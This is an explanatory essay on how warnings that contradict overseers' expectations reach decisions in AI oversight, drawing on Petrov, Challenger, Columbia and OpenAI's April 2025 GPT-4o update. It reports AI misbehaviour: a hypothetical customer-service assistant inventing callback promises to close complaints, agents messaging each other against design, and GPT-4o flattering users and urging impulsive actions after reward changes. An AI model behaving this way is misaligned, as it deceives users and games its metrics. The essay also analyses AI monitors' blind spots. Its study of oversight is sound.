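# Discrepancy throughput in AI oversight: whether signals that contradict expectations reach and change decisions

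## What it means for a contradicting signal to reach a decision

Overseeing an AI system means watching what it does and stepping in when something goes wrong. At a company that trains or sells such systems, testers try out new versions, engineers read logs, managers approve releases, and software scans outputs and raises alarms. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

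Overseers cannot watch everything an AI model does, so they rely on expectations about what it can do, how it can fail and which measurements would reveal a failure. These expectations make up the overseer's *working model*. A team might believe that its coding assistant cannot reach the internet from the test environment, that its likely faults are broken code and unsafe advice, and that a handful of benchmark scores would reveal both. Teams write down only part of their working model. The rest can be inferred from which measurements they put on the dashboard and which tests they leave out of the test plan.

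A *discrepancy* is an observation that the working model rules out or has no category for. Examples would include traffic from that test environment to an outside server, and messages between AI agents whose designers meant them to work in isolation. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes such messages in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations of July 2026.

*Discrepancy throughput* is the share of real discrepancies that a decision-maker receives and weighs in the decision, together with how quickly they arrive. The term is descriptive, not standard. The closest existing concept is probably "authoritative corrigibility", which Tran (2026) proposes for public institutions in *Who Can Change Course?* and which means the capacity to link a well-supported challenge to a decision that changes what people actually do. Tran requires a route by which evidence enters the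 record, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical power to carry it out. These are conditions for a working route, while throughput also covers how many discrepancies get through and how quickly.

### The five stages

Suppose a company that sells an AI assistant for customer service is a week from releasing a new version. The team scores the assistant's answers for accuracy and politeness, but its main metric is the share of complaints the assistant closes without human help. While reading transcripts, a tester sees that the assistant has begun to promise angry customers a call back, though no callback service exists. The customers leave satisfied and their complaints are closed, so the main metric rises.

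The tester first has to *notice* the promise, which is polite and contains no error that the accuracy score would catch. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers need cues they can access, pick out and interpret. If the review tool cut each transcript off after the first answer, even a very attentive tester would miss the promise.

The next step is *recording* the signal. The scoring form has boxes for accuracy and politeness but none for invented commitments. The tester can describe the problem in the comment field, but if they only mention it at lunch, nobody can later find it or count how often it happened.

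Then somebody has to *pass the signal on*. A signal's routing is the set of rules and habits that determine who receives it and how quickly. In this example, the weekly summary averages the scores and omits the comments, so the week looks good to the release manager.

If the comment is passed on, its recipient has to *interpret* it. *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations* (2025) offers an order of checks that carries over well, although it concerns software that compares the logs of a business process with a model of how the process should run. An analyst asks whether the log is faulty, then whether the process model is faulty, and then whether the deviation is a justified exception. The callback promise might be a garbled transcript. The team's expectations might be wrong, because the assistant can fail by making commitments and a closed complaint does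 not mean a solved problem. Or the promise might be legitimate for one client who does run a callback desk. The framework labels a deviation that stems from a faulty process model a "false alarm". That makes sense for someone checking whether clerks followed the rules, but an overseer of AI needs nearly the opposite, since a fault in the working model is the most important thing a discrepancy can reveal.

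The last stage is *deciding*. Someone with stop authority, the recognised power to pause a test, a training run or a release, weighs the promise against the launch date. Going ahead can be legitimate. Tran allows that an institution may keep a system after review, provided it documents its reasons and safeguards and leaves the decision open to revision. Signals often stop just before this stage. In Tran's example, corporate AI ethics staff may recognise a risk but have no right to decide what to do about it. Tran treats separately the case of an authorised person who knows the adverse evidence and does nothing. There the signal has arrived, so the question is why the person did not act.

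### Detection, alarms and review

A detection rate measures only how often discrepancies are noticed, not what happens afterward. The number of alarms is an even worse guide to throughput, because a monitor that sends a thousand messages a day to a channel nobody reads has a throughput of zero.

Human review of single outputs is easier to confuse with throughput, because a person does look at the output and act on it. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer who watches for drift across many cases and eventually retrains the system. A reviewer at the customer-service company could delete the false promise from every conversation she sees, and the people who could change the assistant might still never hear of the problem. Her work is closer to what Manheim and Homewood (2025) call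 control in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Control operates beforehand or in real time, and they complain that writers often fail to distinguish it from oversight. Passi and Singh (2026) likewise argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that AI agents require more than a human in the loop, and they discuss steering and after-the-fact auditing as well as real-time monitoring.

Reviewers can also keep approving decisions without meaningfully verifying them. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) compares G, the rate at which a system generates decisions that need approval, with H, the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. The reviewer can engage with each case while G is at or below H, but once G far exceeds H, approval becomes a formality based on proxy signals, such as a passed automated test. The number of reviewed outputs is therefore a poor measure of how many anyone considered.

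A familiar alarm has a category and an owner. When a monitor flags a request for malware, a ticket opens in a security queue and someone on duty has to close it. The callback promise has no queue, so the tester must first persuade a colleague to take responsibility for it. A company can therefore handle its alarms well and still lose most of its discrepancies, and its statistics won't show the loss because they count only alarms. The malware flag becomes a discrepancy if the request came from one of the company's own test agents, and a discrepancy that recurs will eventually get a category. Sometimes that category is "known and harmless", because people have gradually come to accept a repeated anomaly as normal when it has not yet caused harm. This is called normalisation of deviance.

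### How losses multiply

Suppose each of the five stages passes a signal with a fixed probability, independently of the others. Throughput is then the product of the five probabilities, T = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅. If every stage passes 80% of the signals it receives, T is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so about two thirds of the discrepancies are lost even though each stage works fairly well.

If four stages pass 0.95 and one passes 0.2, the average across stages is still 0.8, but T falls to 0.95⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.16. T can never exceed the pass rate of the weakest stage. Making the four good stages perfect would raise T only to 0.20, while raising the weakest from 0.2 to 0.4 would double T to about 0.33. A company where nobody reads the comment field would therefore gain more from fixing that than from buying a better monitor.

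Independence between stages is unrealistic, mainly because one working model shapes every stage. The people who did not expect the assistant to make promises also designed the form without a box for promises, and they will also read the comment. Suppose half of all discrepancies are easy to grasp and pass each stage with probability 0.95, while the other half are strange and pass with probability 0.65. The average at the noticing stage is again 0.8. Overall throughput is about 0.44, higher than the 0.33 under independence, but it averages 0.77 for the easy signals and 0.12 for the strange ones. An auditor who examined only the deciding stage would find that deciders weigh about 90% of what reaches them, because most of the strange signals have dropped out by then.

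For a similar reason, adding overseers helps less than it seems to. Two monitors that each miss 20% of discrepancies would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but 20% in the worst case, where both miss the same ones. Törnberg points out that supposedly independent AI agents may share underlying models, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement is little independent evidence.

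### Sensitivity, threshold and false alarms

Software does much of the noticing, and the events it looks for are rare. Suppose that a company runs an AI agent 10,000 times and that 10 of the runs are bad. A monitor flags 90% of the bad runs; this share is its *sensitivity*. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 good runs. These are *false alarms*, signals that a person or a monitor passes on although nothing is wrong. The monitor therefore raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. Most alarms are false despite the monitor's respectable error rates because there are so many more good runs than bad ones.

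Such monitors typically give each run a suspicion score and flag every run that scores above a cut-off, the *decision threshold*. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. The middle row below is the case just described, and the other two are invented to show this trade-off.

| Threshold | Bad runs flagged (of 10) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
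| High | 6 | about 10 | 38% |
| Middle | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| Low | 10 | about 500 | 2% |

The low threshold flags every bad run, but fewer of them may reach a decision when reviewers' time is limited. Suppose the staff have time to review 109 alarms properly. With the middle threshold, they see all 9 true alarms. With the low threshold, they face about 510 alarms, and if they pick 109 at random, they see about 2 true ones. Random picking is a harsh assumption, since reviewers who start with the highest scores would recover most of the loss. That works only if the scores are informative, and a monitor built to score known kinds of misbehaviour may not give an unfamiliar kind a useful score.

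The arithmetic also depends on the total number of bad runs, which is stipulated here as 10 but which nobody knows in practice. A company learns of the discrepancies it missed through later harm or outside investigators, if at all. Tran makes a related point about institutions, whose apparent success may reflect systematic false negatives because relevant evidence never entered the decision. A company could roughly estimate throughput by planting known oddities in its test data and tracing how far each one gets. The estimate would probably be too high, since people plant oddities they can already imagine.

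### An alert that deserved rejection

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. Political tension was high at the time, with new American missiles about to arrive in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The episode tests the definition because Petrov acted admirably by rejecting a warning.

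Petrov gave his account thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts. A separate group of operators had registered no missiles, but they counted only as a support service. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, though looking back he put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50.

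Podvig (2025) explains Petrov's reasoning in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch. Petrov also thought a surprise attack was unlikely and did not believe a real one would consist of only a handful of missiles. He knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened.

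It is doubtful that Petrov kept the alert to himself, or that he prevented a nuclear war by doing so, as the popular version says. Podvig concludes that the alarm apparently went up the whole command chain to the General Staff automatically, and that Petrov's assessment followed it. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) counts at least three layers of assessment above Petrov's centre and holds that the Soviet Union would not have launched on a warning alone. The most drastic response open to the General Staff and the political leadership was a preliminary command, which prepares the forces to receive a launch order but does not order a launch. Chatham House credits Petrov with calming a situation that could have led to that command. Podvig finds no evidence that the higher centres were prepared to treat the alarm as a real attack, though he describes the Soviet record as fragmentary and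 dependent on memoirs and interviews.

The missile alert was a familiar alarm, with a category, an owner and a protocol. The discrepancies were the small number of missiles and the lack of visual confirmation. If Podvig's reconstruction is correct, Petrov's conduct counts as a success under the definition above, because within minutes both the alert and the reasons for doubting it reached people with the power to act. It would count as a failure if throughput meant obeying alarms.

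Petrov rejected an instrument reading partly because it did not fit his expectations, and people reject true warnings for the same reason. In his favor, he had looked for evidence from another source and reported his doubt to superiors who could overrule it. By his own estimate, he was also somewhat lucky. The recording stage went worst, and a few days later he received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook.

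### Correcting the action or the expectation

A discrepancy that reaches a decision can lead to a shallow correction or a deep one. The organisational theorist Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, called these single-loop and double-loop learning. *What is Double-Loop Learning?* gives the example of a household thermostat set to 68 degrees. Turning the heating on and off to hold that temperature is single-loop learning, because it corrects the action without changing the setting. Double-loop learning means questioning whether 68 is the right setting.

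At the customer-service company, single-loop learning would be a new instruction that forbids the assistant to promise callbacks. That might be enough to release the new version safely. Double-loop learning would mean questioning the belief that a closed complaint is a solved one, changing how the company measures success, and asking what other problems the old measurement had missed. In the Soviet case, an investigative commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting. Repairing the software is single-loop learning because it corrects the action. Double-loop learning would have meant asking whether computer readouts should outrank the people who look at the picture. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, the system's designers took particular pride in leaving the assessment to computers.

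Argyris held that the overwhelming majority of learning in organisations is single-loop, meaning that it corrects errors without changing the assumptions behind them. Much of it should be, since nobody can reopen every assumption each time something looks odd. But when a repair leaves the working model intact, the form still lacks the box it needed and the summary still omits the comments, so the next discrepancy from the same blind spot is no more likely to reach a decision than the last.

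## Challenger, Columbia and why organisations suppress warnings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Engineers had worried about these joints for years, and some argued for a delay on the evening before the launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the joint's recent history or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch that day if they had known all the facts.

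Noticing caused the least trouble of the five stages a signal has to pass through. Inspectors saw the damage when they took the recovered boosters apart and knew it should not be there.

### Damaged seals, 1977 to 1985

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built each booster in steel segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Two rubber O-rings at each joint between segments kept the burning gas inside. Neither organisation expected hot gas to touch the rings, and both counted on the second ring to hold if the first failed.

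Evidence against the belief in a backup emerged before the shuttle first flew. In a 1977 pressure test, the metal parts of the joint bent apart, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. He drafted memos for his superior's signature in 1978 and 1979, and the Rogers Commission found no reply to either. Marshall reclassified the joint only in December 1982, as one that had no reliable backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver a few days before the next flight. Several managers testified that they still believed the second ring would work in all but exceptional cases.

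Meanwhile, gas was reaching the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them by 0.053 inches, and nobody reported this to the review before the next flight. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Marshall concluded in its problem report, based on this margin of about 5%, that the erosion was no constraint on future launches. Then a ring from the April 1985 flight turned out to have lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. It had never sealed, and only the ring behind it had held the gas.

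That ring came from a joint at the rocket's nozzle. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing a *launch constraint*, a formal requirement to resolve a problem or justify flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the erosion calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the joints between segments. Mulloy replied that a weak leak test had let a faulty ring through, and that Marshall had since raised the test pressure. His explanation was specific and plausible, but both organisations knew that higher test pressure blew holes in the protective putty, and that gas reached the rings through such holes.

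Warnings lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch to that date, and soot blew past the first ring in two joints between segments. An 18-page briefing at Marshall listed low temperature as a factor. The version for the top-level review at headquarters was a single page and did not mention temperature. In August 1985 headquarters did receive a detailed history of the erosion, along with advice that it was safe to fly. The Commission judged that this briefing alone should have led to corrective action before the next flight, so the loss of detail explains only part of the failure.

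That July, Roger Boisjoly, a seal engineer at Thiokol, had warned his vice president in writing that a similar failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although no one had fixed it. When the Commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had recommended this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request but that staff entered the closure by mistake. The constraint therefore did not come up in the final review for *Challenger*.

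### The teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. Cold stiffens rubber, and a stiff ring is slow to follow the metal when the joint opens. Thiokol had measured this in 1985 by pulling metal plates away from a compressed ring. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. In a real booster, Thiokol trusted the second ring to seal only during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

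That evening Thiokol held a teleconference with Marshall and with NASA staff at the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that no temperature limit for the joint existed, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights.

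Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson explained their concerns again, with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers talked it over, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

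Lund told the Commission that the roles had switched. Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that a booster was ready to fly, but that evening its staff tried to prove that the booster would fail, and they could not. Both sides agreed that the data were inconclusive. Inconclusive data delay a launch if the contractor has to show that it is safe, but allow it if the contractor has to show that it is unsafe. Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, but the Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

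Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, then decided not to take the disagreement to the next level. Shortly before midnight, he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager at that level, to say that rough seas might delay the recovery of the boosters and that NASA might lose some parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy maintained afterwards that the O-rings were a matter for his own level, which had settled it. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree recommendation.

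### The flights missing from the chart

One argument that evening concerned the record of past flights. Cherry's *Challenger* reprints the chart the participants discussed and the introduction to a 1989 article by statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. The chart shows seven flights with damaged rings in the joints between segments, plotted by temperature. The points form a rough U, with the worst damage on the coldest flight but some also at 75°F. The participants concluded that the record gave no evidence of a temperature effect. They had left out the undamaged flights because they thought those contained no information about temperature.

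But the question was whether damage was more frequent in the cold, and answering it requires counting the flights without damage too. The table below is a recount from the flight list in the Commission's report. It leaves out one flight whose boosters sank, although the Commission apparently counted that flight as undamaged.

| Flights counted | Joint at 63°F or below | Joint at 66°F or above |
| --- | --- | --- |
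| Damaged flights only, as on the chart | 4 damaged | 3 damaged |
| All 23 flights with recovered boosters | 4 of 4 damaged | 3 of 19 damaged |
| The 15 flights after Marshall raised the leak-test pressure | 4 of 4 damaged | 2 of 11 damaged |

If the seven damaged flights had fallen at random among the 23, the chance of all four of the coldest being damaged would have been about 1 in 250. This figure overstates the case somewhat, because all four cold flights came after the increase in leak-test pressure, itself a suspected cause of damage. Among the 15 flights after that increase, the chance is about 1 in 90. A dividing line at 65°F is also easier to pick after seeing the data. Still, the pattern deserved attention, especially since the bench tests gave a physical reason for it. Simonoff (1999), who lists the same 23 flights for a statistics course, thinks a full plot would certainly have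 raised some alarms.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then used logistic regression to estimate the probability of joint damage at each temperature, and assessed the risk that damage would lead to a catastrophic leak. They estimated the probability of catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more for the launch temperature of 31°F, and about 2% if the launch had waited until the joint reached 60°F. The launch temperature was 22 degrees below that of the coldest earlier flight, so the estimates rely on extrapolation, and I would trust the direction and rough size of the difference more than either number.

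NASA was reluctant to make this kind of calculation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) says the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident, and quotes NASA's former head of reliability as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything."

### Columbia, 2003

Seventeen years later a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and struck the left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing on re-entry, and the crew of seven died on 1 February 2003.

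As with the O-rings, the original design assumed that foam loss would not occur. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003), the shuttle's requirements did not allow foam to shed, and engineers in the early years considered foam loss dangerous. The panels on the front edge of the wing were required to withstand essentially no impact, because nothing was supposed to hit them. Yet foam came off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures, according to the board's findings as published by Spaceflight Now. As shuttles kept returning safely, NASA came to treat foam loss as a maintenance issue.

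According to a NASA (2013) case study for its staff, nobody had ever seen debris as large as the piece that struck *Columbia* hit so late in the ascent. Analysts who reviewed the launch film emailed a report and video clips the day after launch. Their chair, Bob Page, asked the manager Wayne Hale about having the Defense Department photograph the wing in orbit. The board counted three separate requests for images and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, as Spaceflight Now reports.

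No pictures were taken. NASA had procedures for requesting them from the Defense Department but had rarely used them. In the board's account, the head of the mission management team looked for a formal requirement for the images, did not find the engineers who wanted them, and ended the effort. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, William Readdy, a senior NASA official, also failed to take up an offer of satellite images. The engineers needed pictures to find out whether the wing was damaged, but they could get them only by first showing that it probably was. The board recognised the same reversal of the burden of proof as in 1986, because engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

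### Accepting the anomaly

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called the process behind the O-ring decisions the normalisation of deviance. She found that engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially, investigated, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. They then treated each safe return as support for accepting the risk again. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round is no evidence that the next is safe.

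Vaughan and the Commission explain the failure differently. The Commission criticised Marshall for keeping problems to itself and found that Thiokol had given in to a customer. Vaughan argued that the managers were mostly following the rules, and that a series of small judgements, each reasonable in its context, had loosened the standard. Her account better explains why engineers who later opposed the launch had accepted earlier flights. It explains less well why managers did not tell Aldrich, since NASA's procedures required them to report launch constraints to his level. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) adopted her term, "normalization of deviance", for both accidents.

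Warning signs can also accumulate without anyone officially accepting them. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), Barry Turner studied three British disasters and described an "incubation period" in which events that contradict accepted beliefs pile up unnoticed or misunderstood. One of his cases was Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people. Heaps in the area had slid before, and local people had complained about the danger. Turner found that organisations tend to dismiss complaints from outsiders and to concentrate on a different, better-defined problem. In the shuttle programme, that problem was the putty and the leak test, which took much of the attention that the joint itself needed.

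Safety staff are supposed to catch both patterns. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) reports that before the accident, NASA's safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to assess them better.

### Keeping quiet

When Thiokol's managers came back on the line and recommended launching, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody answered. Boisjoly had already argued his case twice and thought there was no point in going on. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, later told the Commission that he would have objected to the launch if he had known almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

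Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed an explanation for such behaviour in *Organizational Silence* (2000). They argued that a whole workforce learns to say little when its managers fear negative feedback, believe that employees are self-interested and see agreement as a sign of health. The article contains no original data. They and Patricia Hewlin then interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these employees, 85% recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with their superiors. The most common reason, given by 30%, was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and 22.5% feared retaliation.

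The sample is small, and the interviewees mostly talked about ordinary matters such as a colleague's competence or their own pay. The 85% is the share of people who had ever held something back, so it does not measure how many concerns go unspoken. The range of reasons for staying silent is more useful. Boisjoly's belief that he could achieve nothing more had little to do with fear of punishment, so a promise not to punish him would not have kept him talking.

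In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared drug errors across eight hospital units, expecting well-led teams to make fewer. But units whose nurses rated their manager's leadership highly had more recorded errors. Edmondson suspected that these units were simply more willing to talk about mistakes, so more of them were recorded. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, visited the units and found large differences in openness that closely matched the error counts. Edmondson later used the term *psychological safety* for a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a superior.

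With only eight units, the study can't establish how general the effect is. But the same problem affects any count of reports, because the number of reported errors depends on both how many errors occur and what share of them people report. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The first files 16 reports and the second 8, so the more dangerous unit looks twice as safe. If the count rises after a change of leadership, care could have got worse or staff could be reporting a larger share of errors. Telling which requires a measure that doesn't depend on willingness to report, such as an independent review of a random sample of patient files.

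Ron Westrum tried to describe whole organisations by how they handle information. *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004) distinguishes three types:

| Culture | What leaders care about most | What happens to people who bring bad news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pathological | Personal power | Leaders punish them |
| Bureaucratic | Rules and departmental territory | Leaders neglect them |
| Generative | The organisation's mission | Leaders train and encourage them |

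NASA in 1986 looks closest to the bureaucratic type. Nobody stopped Boisjoly from speaking, and Mulloy defended his silence towards Aldrich by saying that the matter belonged to his own level. The typology provides useful terms, but it explains little unless somebody classifies an organisation before the accident, because almost any organisation that has just lost a spacecraft will look bureaucratic or worse.

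### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is a worry for the whole literature on ignored warnings. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. His participants read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who had been told the result judged it more probable than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Accident investigators also know the outcome. They start from the failed part and search backwards for memos about it, while memos about parts that never failed stay in the files. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of Marshall, reports that the Rogers Commission considered the accident predictable. Fischhoff's result calls this sort of judgement into question.

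Several facts in the shuttle record support this objection. One NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled that people regarded the boosters as among the least worrying parts of the shuttle. Mulloy testified that his level handled many problems that never reached Aldrich. Boisjoly had supported flying in normal temperatures, and he told the teleconference that he could not quantify his concern. Wujek (1995), in a classroom exercise on the O-rings, reports Boisjoly's statement that the data used in the exercise were not available before the accident. Even under the 13% estimate, a safe launch was possible. Had *Challenger* survived, the teleconference would probably have been remembered as a false alarm, and 31°F would have become the new lower limit of experience.

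I think the objection defeats the claim that the accident was obvious, but not most of the criticism of the decision. Boisjoly wrote his memo six months before the launch. The failure to tell Aldrich, the mistaken closure of the constraint and the reversed burden of proof would have been faults even if *Challenger* had landed safely. The criticism is stronger still for *Columbia*, because the engineers were asking only for pictures, and nobody had to believe that the wing was broken to think they were worth taking. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough.

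A fair test of whether organisations neglect good warnings would take every serious objection logged over some period, including those not followed by trouble, and compare how often trouble followed an objection with how often it occurred when nobody had objected. Suppose that a serious failure followed 10 of 500 objections and 5 of 5,000 similar cases without an objection. Failure would be twenty times as likely after an objection, which would make objections very informative, yet 98% of them would be false alarms. Whether managers should have acted on all 500 would depend on how much time and money 490 unnecessary delays or inspections would waste, which would be little if each required only a photograph but considerable if each meant cancelling a launch.

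Reviewers judging how managers handled the objections would need the files as they stood on the day of the decision, with successes and failures mixed together and the outcomes removed. If managers had dismissed objections just as often before uneventful flights, that habit alone could not explain why one particular flight failed. Managers could still be at fault, because a bad habit can raise the risk of every flight. The shuttle had only two fatal accidents in its first 113 flights, too few for much of a comparison, so reviewers would have to use smaller failures such as eroded O-rings or foam strikes. They would also have to include the uneventful flights, which the participants in the 1986 teleconference left off their chart.

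## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' impressions against the metrics

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default AI model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some of the most vocal users immediately complained that it now flattered them absurdly. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

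Researchers call it *sycophancy* when an AI model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. According to OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. Fortune reports that on Tuesday afternoon Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the rollback was complete for free users.

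OpenAI now considers the launch a mistake. The people who approved the update knew that some of the company's expert testers had sensed a problem. By contrast, the officials who made the final decision to launch *Challenger* had not heard about the engineers' continuing opposition.

### The review before launch

OpenAI updates GPT-4o by training it further on how to answer. In the reinforcement learning stage, GPT-4o writes responses, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the system used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

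The company then put the update through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | What it showed in April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on prepared datasets | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No result that stopped the launch |
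| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff converse with the new version and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| A/B tests | A small group of users tries the new version, and staff compare ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, though OpenAI knew about the danger. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not made that work part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

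Their investigation also describes an earlier warning. In March, Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. But the team that investigated misuse was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company did not yet search for psychological distress. OpenAI therefore recognized sycophancy as a possible failure, but the measurements it used to decide on a launch did not cover it.

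The post-mortem offers a partial explanation. OpenAI was seeing more use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before, but had not made this a primary focus of its safety work. A test plan built around malicious users would miss a fault that mainly affected people with no bad intentions.

### How specific the warning was

OpenAI and the Times disagree about what the testers reported. According to OpenAI, some testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

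Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a sharper objection. The update, known inside the company as HH, went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team told them that HH had felt off to the team, too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The article names none of these people, nor the four employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

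Both accounts could be accurate if the word "sycophancy" stayed in the Slack channel and the launch review heard only general unease about tone. In that case the signal reached the decision without its most useful detail, much as the temperature finding dropped out of the shuttle briefings. If the people who approved HH had read the channel, they overruled a diagnosis, which is harder to excuse than overruling a hunch. The channel's messages and the notes of the launch review would show which happened.

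Neither account identifies who made the final choice. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and OpenAI writes only that "we" decided. It describes the question as whether to withhold an update with positive evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Under that framing, the testers had to make a case against the launch without any numbers to support it. Boisjoly had the same difficulty when he could not quantify his concern about the O-rings.

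### Why the numbers looked good

People often like being flattered, so a sycophantic update is likely to do well in an A/B test meant to show whether it is an improvement. The good A/B result was therefore almost no evidence against the testers' concern.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a new version is sycophantic, and that a sycophantic version wins an A/B test 80% of the time while a sound one wins 70% of the time. After a win, the chance that the version is sycophantic is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.56), or about 22%, so the team should be slightly more worried than before. These figures are invented, but a win should raise the team's concern whenever a sycophantic version is more likely to win than a sound one.

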